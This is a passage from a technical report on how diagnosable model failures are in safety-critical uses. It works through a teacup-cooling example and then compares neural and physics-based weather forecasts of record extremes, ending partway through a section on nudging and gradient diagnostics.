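# Failure legibility as a criterion for choosing model architectures in safety-critical uses

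## What a diagnosable failure is, and which kinds of model are compared

Forecasting offices, fire services, engineering firms and hospitals rely on models to predict what nobody can observe yet, such as tomorrow's wind, the path of a fire, the stress in a part that has not been built, or a patient's risk of stroke. Often they can choose among several models for the same job. Suppose one of two models has a slightly smaller average error on past cases, but when the other is wrong, the staff can usually find out why and fix it. Which should they use where a wrong prediction can kill someone?

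Average error is not enough to choose between models, because a single score can hide important shortcomings of a system (Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz, 2018, *Towards Accountable AI*). How soon people can check a prediction also matters. In *Headlines and inside stories*, the climate modeller Schneider (2026) argues that people can trust a black-box weather model because they can compare its forecasts with the weather every day. Engineers and planners have to act on an aircraft design or a climate projection long before any such check, so Schneider wants people to be able to audit each step from assumptions to outcome in those cases. The argument is convincing for aircraft, but for weather it overlooks rare storms, because checking forecasts on a thousand ordinary days reveals little about how well the model would predict winds stronger than any on record.

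In a related, older dispute, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends interpretable models and her opponents reply that accuracy matters more. But people cannot always trace the errors of a model they can read, so traceability needs its own definition.

### The four steps

Failure legibility, or diagnosability, is how readily people can notice that a model has erred, find where, name the cause and repair it. The term "failure legibility" has no settled meaning in the literature. For instance, *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) calls a language model's mistake legible if a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations can still recover the right answer. This narrower definition concerns information that a model carries but does not use, and applying it requires access to the model's internals.

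The closest published concept to a diagnosable failure comes from climate science. In *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels at which scientists can understand a model. At the instrumental level, they know how well it performs. At the statistical level, they can relate its inputs to its outputs. At the component level, they can point to the part that causes its erratic behaviour or its success. Component-level understanding covers finding and naming the part at fault, but not noticing the error beforehand or fixing it afterwards.

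Diagnosing and repairing a failure takes four steps. Detection means that a person notices the error or an automatic check flags it. Localisation means finding the part or the input at fault. Attribution means naming the cause correctly, and repair means making a change that removes the error. Control engineers have long used a similar scheme. *Fault Diagnosis in Information-Poor Systems* divides diagnosis into detection, isolation (the class and place of the fault) and identification (its type, size and cause). Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, is looser. Under its entry *fault diagnosis* (2015), a diagnosis may include the fault's place and cause but need not. Its entry *fault localization* (2015) requires finding the faulty item only at the level that suits maintenance. For example, a forecasting office that can replace a cloud scheme, but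 not a single number inside it, needs to trace an error only as far as the cloud scheme.

The steps are worth separating because success at one does not guarantee success at the next. *DeepFD* (2022) compared tools that look for bugs in programs for training neural networks. On 52 faulty programs, the tool UMLAUT detected a fault in 50 and diagnosed 14 correctly; DeepFD detected 47 and diagnosed 27. UMLAUT's developers had assumed that every network ends in a classification layer, so the tool reported that layer as missing from networks that did not need it, and an engineer who trusted the report would have changed a part that was not faulty.

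Good evidence also doesn't guarantee a correct attribution. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) tested whether language models could attribute 260 incidents to the process itself, a measuring instrument or the path the data travelled. Purpose-built detectors attributed 90.0% correctly. The best language model, given the detectors' evidence but not their verdict, attributed 59.2% correctly. When the data path was at fault, the language models often blamed an instrument, even if the evidence listed values outside the declared range.

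### A cup cooling in a room

A small constructed example introduces the kinds of model. A cup of tea at 90 degrees Celsius stands in a room at 20. Newton's law of cooling relates the cup's rate of cooling to the gap between its temperature *T* and the room's temperature *R*:

d*T*/d*t* = −*k*(*T* − *R*), which gives *T*(*t*) = *R* + (*T*₀ − *R*)e^(−*kt*)

Here *T*₀ is the starting temperature and *k* is a constant that depends on the cup. Someone measured *k* earlier, with reliable instruments, as 0.04 per minute.

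The law with its one constant is a physics-based model, meaning that it computes its predictions from physical equations, with approximations and tuned constants where necessary, and contains no trained network. Because it is so small, it is also a glass-box model, one whose whole computation a person can read. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, put such laws among the most readable models because people can foresee their general behaviour without computing anything. Here, the cup ends at room temperature whatever the value of *k*. Other models belong to only one of these classes. A global weather model is physics-based but too large for anyone to read from end to end, and a short regression that estimates a patient's risk from age and blood pressure is a glass-box model but contains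 no physics.

A neural network trained on records of past cups, with the time and the room thermometer's reading as inputs, is a black-box model. Its many parameters have no meaning to its users. The other two classes combine the network with the law. A physics-informed model is a network trained with an added penalty that grows with the equation residual, the amount by which a prediction fails to satisfy the equation, here d*T*/d*t* + *k*(*T* − *R*). A hybrid model computes one part from the law and learns the rest, called the learned correction, from data. "Structured model" is the general name for the physics-based, physics-informed, hybrid and glass-box classes.

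Now suppose the room thermometer has read 5 degrees too high all along. Every record gives the room temperature as 25 degrees when it is 20, and all the models depend on those records. The cup thermometer is accurate.

| Minutes after pouring | Cup | Cooling law, with the room at 25 | Learned correction in the hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 58.4 | 60.7 | −2.3 |
| 30 | 41.1 | 44.6 | −3.5 |
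| 60 | 26.4 | 30.9 | −4.5 |
| 240 | 20.0 | 25.0 | −5.0 |

The cooling law is visibly wrong. Its error starts at zero and grows towards 5 degrees, following 5(1 − e^(−*kt*)). This lasting error suggests that *R* is wrong, because a wrong *k* would produce an error that rises and then dies away as both curves approach the same room temperature. Fitting *R* to the cup's temperatures gives 20.

Even here, a user cannot tell from the records alone which thermometer is wrong. The law contains only the difference between the two temperatures, so a cup thermometer that read 5 degrees too low in a room truly at 25 would produce exactly the same records. The user can find the faulty one by testing both in ice water, where an accurate thermometer reads 0. A hasty user can also misdiagnose the failure by adjusting the constant *k*. Refitting it to the four times in the table moves it from 0.04 to about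 0.047 and cuts the error at one hour from 4.5 degrees to 2.5. This makes the model look better, but its prediction after four hours is still 25 degrees because the temperature error remains.

The black-box network is much more accurate. It learns from the records that cups end 5 degrees below the reading on the wall, and its predictions match the cup throughout, so there is no error to detect until someone replaces the thermometer. If the network learned from rooms of many temperatures, it then predicts that a cup in a 20-degree room will cool to 15. If all its records came from one room, the new reading requires extrapolation (prediction for conditions outside the range of the training data), and nobody can know the result in advance. A post-hoc explanation, an account of a trained model's output produced by a separate method, would help little because a map of influential inputs would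 show that the room reading matters, which should also be true of a sound model.

In the physics-informed network, the records pull the prediction towards 20 degrees and the penalty pulls it towards 25. If the developer gives equal weight to a degree of disagreement with either, the network predicts about 22.5 after four hours. It then misses the cup's temperature by 2.5 degrees and leaves an equation residual of 0.1 degrees per minute, and more training removes neither error. A careful developer would notice the conflict, but a badly trained network can show the same errors. In *Beyond Classification and Prediction*, Meskhidze examined two such projects in astronomy, one on shock waves at the edge of the solar wind and one on gravity near asteroids, and found that both teams struggled to balance the terms of the training objective. Meskhidze concludes that a penalty in training improves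 predictions without making the network more transparent. Building physical knowledge into the network's design can make it more transparent, as when the asteroid team fused a known gravity model with the network's solution.

The hybrid model is as accurate as the black box because training fits the correction to the law's errors. The fault doesn't show in the total, but the developer can print the correction separately, as in the last column of the table. A correction that levels off at 5 degrees looks much more like an instrument's offset than like the behavior of tea. When the new thermometer arrives, this model also predicts 15 degrees, and the developer can repair it by deleting the correction and keeping the law.

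So the two models with the best scores make predictions that hide the fault. This result depends on when the thermometer went wrong. If it had drifted only after the models were trained on accurate readings from many rooms, all four would predict a cup at about 25 degrees, and the choice between them would depend on what the staff could do next.

### Four properties that come apart

The cup example helps to distinguish four properties of a model that people often confuse: being interpretable, being physically consistent, being accurate, and failing in a way that others can diagnose.

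Interpretability concerns a model's structure. Gambhir and colleagues note that Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with the wrong value for its constant, and the cooling law is just as readable with *k* at 0.047. Being able to read a model does not guarantee a diagnosis. If a draught from an open window cools the cup and the formula has no term for it, a person can read every symbol without learning what is missing.

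Physical consistency means that a prediction satisfies the known equations. With the room temperature set to 25 degrees, the cooling law's prediction satisfies its equation exactly at every moment but ends up 5 degrees off. An automatic check on the equation residual would not catch this error, because the check uses the same faulty temperature reading.

Before the new thermometer arrives, the black-box network is accurate but not diagnosable. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that two models can behave identically while one computes soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts. It also claims that benchmarks may reveal when a model fails but not why or how to fix it, which in effect means that accuracy tests can only detect failures.

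A model's failures can be diagnosable even if the model is unreadable, violates conservation of energy and is badly wrong for some designs. Engineers often use a surrogate, a fast model trained to imitate a slow simulation or experiment, which may have all these faults. An engineer who doubts it can still run the simulation at the suspect point, see where the two disagree, add runs from that region and train again. Meskhidze considers black boxes of this kind unproblematic for much the same reason, since scientists can always return to the simulation. This safeguard is external to the model and only as good as the simulation.

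These properties tend to help one another. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) compared ways of scoring a language model's confidence, including one based on answers to named sub-questions and one based on paraphrases of the same question. The sub-questions ranked cases no better on most comparisons and led to a confident mistake in one of two worked examples. But a reviewer could see which answer had made the score wrong, whereas the paraphrase method gave no sign of its failure.

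O'Loughlin and colleagues concede that even a climate model built from physical modules can have a fault that belongs to no single module, because the modules interact. They propose using experiments to address this. In a later abstract, *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science*, O'Loughlin (2026) stresses that scientists who know a model's parts can ask whether a fault would persist if they altered one of them, and can design a test to find out.

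### The four fields

The cases in this report come from four fields. Weather forecasters now run neural networks alongside physics-based models, and Dumé (2026) reported in *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* that the networks struggle with events that have no precedent in their training data. Fire services use models of wind, slope and fuel to estimate how fast and in which direction a wildfire will spread, sometimes with only hours to evacuate people. Engineers replace slow simulations of flow, heat or stress with surrogate models, including physics-informed and hybrid ones, and may build designs based on their predictions. Doctors use models to estimate a patient's risk from records or to find disease in an X-ray.

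These cases are useful because each contains an error that one can follow from detection to repair, or to the step where the diagnosis failed. Some of the errors arose in real use or in testing. Others are planted flaws, which researchers put into a model to count how many people find them.

Few studies report counts of that kind. The comparison of bug-finding tools does, giving the number of correct diagnoses out of 52. More often, someone traces one error in one model, which shows that tracing was possible in that case but not how often it would succeed. Much of the literature, including Schneider's essay and the work on component-level understanding, consists of arguments, based on how models are built, about how easily people should be able to correct them.

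## Weather: forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Neural networks that beat physics-based weather models on average did worse when the weather broke records. This error was well documented, and people can check forecasts every day, but researchers still disagreed in 2026 about its cause. The two proposed explanations called for different fixes.

### Physics-based, neural and ensemble forecasts

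A physics-based forecast begins with an analysis, which is an estimate of the current state of the whole atmosphere. A weather centre makes the analysis by combining recent observations with an earlier forecast. A computer then divides the atmosphere into cells and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture from one moment to the next. Approximate formulas with tuned constants represent clouds and other processes smaller than a cell. The usual benchmark is HRES, the most detailed single forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It has cells about 9 km wide and 137 vertical levels.

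Neural weather models usually learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather made by feeding decades of observations into one fixed version of a physics-based model. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next six hours. Training adjusts a network's parameters to minimize the difference between its predictions and the reanalysis, often measured by squared error. A trained network produces a forecast in minutes, but most networks still start from an analysis produced by a physics-based system.

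Small differences in the starting state grow as a forecast runs (though some neural models fail to reproduce this growth), so a single run shows only one of many possible futures. Weather centres therefore also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting states or calculations. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble has 50 members in the comparisons below. If 15 of the 50 break a town's heat record, the forecast chance of a record is 30%. Forecasters call a single-valued forecast deterministic and one that gives chances probabilistic.

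### The first diagnosis: neural networks cannot extrapolate

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares HRES with GraphCast and two other deterministic neural models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The records are the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, for each land cell outside Antarctica and each calendar month. For 2020, ERA5 contains 162,751 cases of heat beyond those records, 32,991 of cold and 53,345 of wind. The heat cases make up fewer than one in a thousand of the land cells and times tested, so a model can do badly on them with almost no effect on its average score.

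Across all cases, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), and all three networks forecast wind better. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had smaller errors than the networks at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage at lead times of a few days or less. The result was the same for 2018. The networks forecast too few records and made them too mild. Their errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if each network had a soft limit near the most extreme value in its training data. HRES's errors grew much less with this margin.

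Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks have a structural problem with extrapolation. In their account, a network essentially interpolates between past weather patterns, whereas physical equations still hold when a record is broken. They suggested adding simulated extremes to the training data, or building hybrid and physics-informed models. They also mentioned another possible explanation, that a network trained on squared error predicts an average, which smooths out sharp peaks. But they expected probabilistic networks, which do not have to average, to face similar difficulties because they learn from the same reanalysis. Other researchers tested that expectation within months.

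An earlier experiment seemed to support the extrapolation diagnosis, and its design was stronger because the experimenters controlled the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained 25 copies of the neural model FourCastNet, five on each of five versions of ERA5. One version was complete, and another excluded every sample with a strong tropical cyclone, roughly Category 3 and above. As a control, they cut a third version to the same reduced size by dropping samples at random but keeping the strong storms. The last two versions each lacked strong storms from one basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

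The networks trained without strong storms failed to forecast them. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of the 255 forecasts from networks trained on the complete data reached the central pressure of a Category 5 storm, below 970 hectopascals, though about a day late. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms, the pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals throughout the five days. When Sun and colleagues started these networks from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the networks forecast that it would weaken. The control networks did about as well as those trained on the complete data, so the smaller quantity of data did not cause the failure.

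The networks trained without strong storms matched the others on everyday weather and on storm tracks, so a forecaster could not have detected the problem from either score or from the forecasts themselves. The direction of the error also matters. *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?*, UC Santa Cruz's public account of the experiment, says that underestimating a Category 5 hurricane is far worse than ordering an unnecessary evacuation.

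Two further results complicate the diagnosis. Networks trained without strong storms in one ocean could still forecast some there, evidently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Sun and colleagues also found that, within about 200 km of a storm's centre, the forecasts violated the physical balance between pressure and wind, whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. Physical inconsistency therefore does not explain why only some networks could forecast Category 5 storms, and a check on the equation residual would have flagged those that could as well as those that could not.

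This experiment demonstrates a failure to extrapolate to storms stronger than any in the training data, anywhere in the tropics. A local heat record is often a much weaker test, because the same network also learns from hotter places. For example, forty degrees may be unprecedented in London but ordinary in Seville.

### Why squared error rewards the average

A small invented example shows how a network can undershoot records for a different reason. Suppose that today's observations leave three possibilities for a town five days from now: 34 degrees with a chance of 70%, 39 degrees with 20%, and 42 degrees with 10%. The town's record is 38. A deterministic network has to give one number, *x*, and over many such situations its average squared error is

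0.7(*x* − 34)² + 0.2(*x* − 39)² + 0.1(*x* − 42)²

The expression is smallest when *x* is the mean of the possible outcomes:

0.7 × 34 + 0.2 × 39 + 0.1 × 42 = 35.8

A forecast of 35.8 has an average squared error of about 8.2, compared with 11.4 for a forecast of 34 and 18.4 for 39. Training therefore pushes the forecast towards 35.8, even though the network has learned the chances perfectly. That temperature is below the record and cannot occur in this example.

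In towns where the record fell, the forecast was 3.2 degrees too low when the temperature reached 39, one degree above the record, and 6.2 degrees too low when it reached 42, four degrees above. The error grew by one degree for each degree above the record, a pattern that Zhang and colleagues interpret as a ceiling. Averaged over all towns, the errors cancel because the forecast was 1.8 degrees too high in the 70% of cases where the temperature peaked at 34.

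Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove the general version. Let *Z* be the outcome, *μ* its mean given everything a forecaster could know, and *u* a threshold such as the old record. Among the cases where the outcome passes the threshold, the expected error of a perfect mean forecast is

E[*μ* − *Z* | *Z* > *u*] = *μ* − E[*Z* | *Z* > *u*] < 0

Raising *u* removes the mildest of the selected outcomes, so the error becomes more negative or stays the same. Real error curves combine data from many places and dates, so they may not follow the formula exactly. The proof does not determine whether a particular network has a ceiling, but it shows that undershoot that grows with the record margin is not, by itself, evidence of one.

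A physics-based run produces one possible future rather than an average, so it makes different errors. If 100 towns are in the situation above, and a single run of a perfect physical model picks one of the three outcomes at random for each, it will forecast about 30 records. That is the right number, but only about 9 will be in the right towns, which leaves about 21 misses and 21 false alarms. The averaging network raises no false alarms but misses all 30 records. A score that covers only the towns where a record occurred leaves out the false alarms.

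### Misses and false alarms

Real forecasts show the same contrast. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third network, Aurora, for forecasts from 708 start times in 2022. Its second author also led the original study. The paper scored all four against the same ECMWF analyses. The table gives its results for heat and wind, pooled over lead times from one to ten days. A miss is a record that the model failed to forecast, and a false alarm is a forecast record that did not happen.

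| Model | Heat records missed | Heat forecasts that were false alarms | Wind records missed | Wind forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 96% | 76% |

HRES forecast about one and a half times as many heat records as occurred, and Aurora forecast fewer than two fifths as many. Which model looks better depends on how the score treats these errors. If the score counts only cases where a record fell, HRES does better, as it did in the original study. Biegert and colleagues also used a score that includes false alarms, and on that score HRES did considerably worse than the networks at longer lead times. But that score penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and a fire service or a hospital might well want misses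 penalised more heavily.

To explain the scores, they separated two properties of a forecast. Discrimination is how well the forecast tells dangerous situations from harmless ones. Miscalibration is the error that a user could remove by relabelling the model's outputs. In the invented example, a network that gives 35.8 for towns at risk and 30 for towns not at risk discriminates well, and a forecaster who knew how the network behaved could read 35.8 as a 30% chance of a record. The four real models discriminated about equally well, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and most of the difference in their scores came from miscalibration.

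In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) applied the same recalibration to every model and found GraphCast and FuXi more informative than HRES in most settings, including at record thresholds. They fitted the recalibration to the same forecasts they evaluated, so the result measures how much information the forecasts contain, and an operational service would be able to use less of that information.

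Relabelling the networks' outputs made up the gap, so the networks must have had the information needed to forecast records. The wind results are less reassuring, because GraphCast and Pangu-Weather missed over 90% of wind records and, when they did forecast one, were wrong more often than HRES.

### Neural ensembles on record heat

The averaging explanation implies a repair: train the network to predict the range of outcomes. WeatherNext 2, from Google, does this with the continuous ranked probability score. If *X* and *X*′ are two members drawn at random from the ensemble and *y* is the outcome, the score is

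E|*X* − *y*| − ½E|*X* − *X*′|

A lower score is better. The first term penalises distance from the outcome and the second rewards spread among the members. In the example, an ensemble whose members all predict 35.8 scores 2.5 on average, and one whose members all predict 34 scores 1.8. An ensemble with 70% of its members at 34, 20% at 39 and 10% at 42 scores 1.3, the lowest possible, so training on this score no longer rewards leaving out the record. Google DeepMind's GenCast uses another method, diffusion, in which a network learns to turn random noise into one plausible future at a time.

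*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler et al., 2026) compares operational versions of WeatherNext 2 and GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the ensemble at forecasting whether record heat would occur, and GenCast was 21% better, on a score that counts both misses and false alarms. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every physics-based member had predicted in the forecasts made 36 and 12 hours ahead, while GenCast gave a substantial chance to temperatures near the one observed.

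The members of the physics-based ensemble were too alike, which is also a diagnosable error. Wessel and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, fitted cell by cell to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, which reduced the share of records above every member to 9–16%. They did this without finding which part of the physical model caused the error. The corrected ensemble predicted too many records and still scored worse than the neural ensembles.

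Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to cold and wind, using four neural ensembles on a coarser grid. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% on heat records and 34–41% on cold records. At ten days, their advantage had shrunk to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind records at two days, three of the four were 16–19% better than the physics-based ensemble, and the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. At ten days, for winds far beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2 and one other neural ensemble did slightly worse than the physics-based ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 predicted such winds about five times as often as they occurred.

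About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records at two days came from cases where no record fell, because it gave less probability to records that did not happen. When a record did fall, its forecasts were about 3% worse than those of the physics-based ensemble on a score of the whole predicted range. Avoiding false alarms is valuable to an office that issues warnings, but Wessel and colleagues' count of records above every member's forecast is more relevant to someone who cares mainly about missed heatwaves.

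### The effect of the reference data

All of these studies need a dataset of observed weather to score forecasts against, and the available datasets differ. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record-heat cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analyses, but only 317,268 appear in both. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast had been fine-tuned on the operational analyses, and they clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against those analyses. Against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble predicted record occurrence better in three-day forecasts, which were valid at midnight Greenwich time, while the neural models did better in forecasts valid at noon. To help settle the question, Wessel and colleagues also scored the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The neural ensembles again did better, by 7–19% for records, although 50–52% of station records exceeded every member's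 forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

The choice of reference data also weakens the original finding on heat. Van Velthoven and colleagues re-examined two-day forecasts for 2020, using the same set of heat records but measuring error against two datasets, ERA5 and ECMWF's analyses, neither of which is the true weather. Against ERA5, the typical error was 1.4 degrees for GraphCast and 2.3 for HRES. Against ECMWF's analyses, it was 1.4 for GraphCast and 0.9 for HRES. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison had followed common practice and scored the networks against ERA5 and HRES against its own analyses, which gives each model its better reference. They had also scored every model against ECMWF's analyses, and HRES did best there too.

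HRES had the smaller error on observed wind records with every dataset Van Velthoven and colleagues used, so the original finding holds up best for wind. It is still unclear whether averaging, missing knowledge or something else explains this finding.

### Which steps of the diagnosis succeeded

The models' underestimates of record extremes were easy to detect once somebody scored the records separately, and several teams have now measured them. They were much harder to detect at the time of a forecast, because a deterministic network gives a plausible temperature and nothing else.

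Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the errors on record heat was at best incomplete. They were right that the networks' forecasts were too low, but this did not show that the networks could not extrapolate. Someone who acted on their explanation might have added physical constraints and kept the squared-error target, but training a physics-informed network to minimise squared error still favours predicting the average. The better explanation followed from the training objective, which the developers had chosen and published, and a standard result in statistics. Nobody needed to examine the networks' parameters or locate the fault inside them to find it.

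The evidence for probabilistic training as a repair comes from comparing finished systems. Neural ensembles differ from GraphCast in architecture and training data as well as target, and Van Velthoven and colleagues say they did not isolate the effect of probabilistic training. A cleaner test would train one network twice, changing only the objective. None of the October comparisons repeats the hurricane-withholding experiment with a neural ensemble, so the ensembles' successes on local heat records do not show how they would forecast a storm stronger than any in their training data.

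This case gives little reason to prefer a physics-based model on the grounds that its errors are easier to diagnose. Forecasters can write down the equations of HRES, but they did not learn from them why its ensemble was too narrow, and the fix was statistical. The advantage of the equations here is that they do not depend on past storms, which matters most in the situation Sun and colleagues created.

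### What the physics-based model now costs in accuracy

ECMWF runs both a physics-based and a neural forecasting system, so its figures are a fair guide to how they compare in everyday weather. The neural system, AIFS, has errors 5–15% lower for most variables up to 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. For rain, ECMWF puts the improvement at about 10%, which gives an extra half a day to a day of warning.

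The gap is larger for the paths of tropical cyclones, on which evacuations depend. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares the model behind WeatherNext 2 with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of them, the neural model gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position. The lead has held against other competitors in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports track errors up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. Google DeepMind's model had the smallest errors of all the publicly available guidance in the comparison. Five days ahead, its errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the Center's official forecast, which human forecasters refine. The figures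 leave out ECMWF's physics-based model, so they don't show how much accuracy would be lost by choosing it in 2026.

Evacuation planners need forecasts that are steady as well as accurate. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the smallest track errors, but its early forecasts jumped from run to run. The Center's forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy for steadier forecasts because officials have to base expensive decisions on them.

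The physics-based model still has an advantage over some neural ones in forecasting storm strength. In Chalumeau and colleagues' test, both neural ensembles made the strongest winds too weak, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) at ECMWF traced the same weakness in AIFS to deterministic training and a grid too coarse for the core of a storm. They trained a second, smaller system on storms from 2016 to 2024 to predict the error in AIFS's intensity forecasts. On the storms of 2025, the correction reduced the average error in wind speed from almost 29 knots too low to about 2 knots too low.

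That repair casts some doubt on the first of the two causes. The correction used only information already in the coarse forecast, so the forecast contained information about a storm's strength that its winds did not show. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), a paper by the developers of the neural model WeatherNext Cyclones, adds to that doubt. The model's inputs are far coarser than those of regional hurricane models, yet for storms of 2023–2025 its forecasts of track, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later.

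The ECMWF correction so far applies only to the single AIFS forecast, and its developers are still extending it to the ensemble that hurricane forecasters prefer. Lowry advised readers to expect the ensemble to underestimate storm strength during the 2026 season.

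## Weather: tracing the errors of neural forecast models

Researchers explained the neural models' errors on record heat from how the models had been trained. A forecasting office that has just missed a storm wants to know why that particular forecast was wrong. In Gizmodo's *AI Is Changing the Way We Predict the Weather* (April 2026), computer scientist Rose Yu of the University of California San Diego said of neural models, "When they bust a forecast, diagnosing why is harder." Eco-Business' *The part Chinese AI could play in predicting extreme weather* makes the stronger claim that the errors of AI forecasts can't be tracked and explained.

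Yu's remark is an expert's judgement, not a measurement. One way to check it is to try the methods that forecasters use on physics-based models on a neural network. Two of the three main methods work on a network, and both are faster and easier to use there. The third does not work on a network, and it is the most helpful for identifying a physical cause.

### How forecasters trace an error in a physics-based model

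A physics-based model computes each change in temperature as a sum of terms, such as the heat clouds release and the heat the air loses by radiation. Forecasters can output every term, and they do this for the first few hours of many forecasts, while the model is still close to the observed weather. After five days, an error in the modelled clouds would have altered the sunshine, winds and neighbouring regions, and every term would look wrong.

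Suppose a model gives the following average changes over the first six hours for a layer of air 5 km above a tropical ocean. The numbers are invented.

| Process | Temperature change in six hours (°C) |
|---|---|
| Radiation | −0.4 |
| Rising air, which cools as it expands | −1.1 |
| Condensation in storm clouds | +1.7 |
| Total | +0.2 |

If the analyses show no average change over the same hours, the model warms the layer by 0.2 degrees too much. Forecasters can't identify the faulty term from the table alone, because too much heat from condensation and too little cooling by radiation would produce the same surplus. So they map the surplus. If it appears only where storms are common, and at the height where condensation releases most heat, they suspect the cloud scheme, change it and run the model again. A smaller surplus supports the diagnosis but doesn't prove it, because a wrong change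 to the cloud scheme can cancel an error in the radiation, as with the refitted constant in the cup example.

Nudging traces an error to a region. Forecasters rerun a failed forecast while pulling one part of the atmosphere towards what actually happened. To do so, they add a term to the equation for each variable *X* in that region:

−(1/*τ*)(*X* − *X*_ref)

Here *X*_ref is the value from a later analysis and *τ* is a time that sets the strength of the pull. If *τ* is six hours, a temperature 3 degrees too high falls by an extra half a degree per hour. If nudging the tropics corrects a forecast for Europe, the error in Europe came from the tropics or passed through them.

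In a sensitivity run, forecasters change a starting value or a constant and see how much the forecast changes. Each change requires another run. To get the effect of every starting value at once, a weather centre needs an adjoint, a companion program that traces small changes backwards from the forecast to the starting state.

### Nudging and gradients on a neural model

Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok (2025), in *Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models*, tried nudging and sensitivity analysis on ConvCastNet, a small network of their own. It predicts the weather in steps of 12 hours on a three-degree grid, with cells about 330 km wide at the equator. A network has no equation to which they could add a term, so they mixed its output with the ERA5 reanalysis after every step:

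*X* = *Λ* *X*_f + (1 − *Λ*) *X*_t

*X*_f is the network's forecast, *X*_t is the reanalysis value, and *Λ* is a weight between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly from place to place. Where *Λ* is 1 the forecast is unchanged, and where it is 0 the reanalysis replaces the forecast. If the network predicts 18 degrees, the reanalysis value is 14 and *Λ* is 0.25, the next step starts from 15.

They nudged three regions where errors grew quickly and looked for improvements elsewhere. Nudging the tropics, between about 20 degrees south and 20 degrees north, did little for the middle latitudes. After eight days the benefit had spread only 10 to 15 degrees beyond the nudged zone. Some places further away improved by up to 5%, but those gains were not statistically significant. Nudging the boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, helped much more. The improvement spread upwards and was strongest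 above the stormy mid-latitude oceans. Nudging the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, also improved forecasts lower down after some days, as researchers had already found with physics-based models.

This shows where the errors are but not what causes them. ConvCastNet's highest level lies in the lower stratosphere, so its trouble there may simply reflect the missing levels above. Nudging the boundary layer also worsened some forecasts of air pressure patterns, mainly in the tropical upper air and the stratosphere, possibly because a mixture of forecast and reanalysis differs from anything in the network's training data. The network is also much coarser than the ones forecasters use, so the finding about the tropics may not hold for those.

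This kind of search is practical because neural models run quickly. Perkan and colleagues started forecasts every fifth day over three years, which gives about 220 start dates. With one free run and three nudged runs per date, that comes to nearly 900 forecasts. Even Nvidia's FourCastNet 3, a much larger network, makes a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one graphics processor (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026, *HealDA*). At that speed, 900 forecasts would take less than 15 hours.

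The network's other advantage is that the software for training it can compute gradients automatically. A gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in each input on a chosen output. Perkan and colleagues chose as their output the total error *E* in a region:

*E* = Σ |*S*_t − *S*_f|

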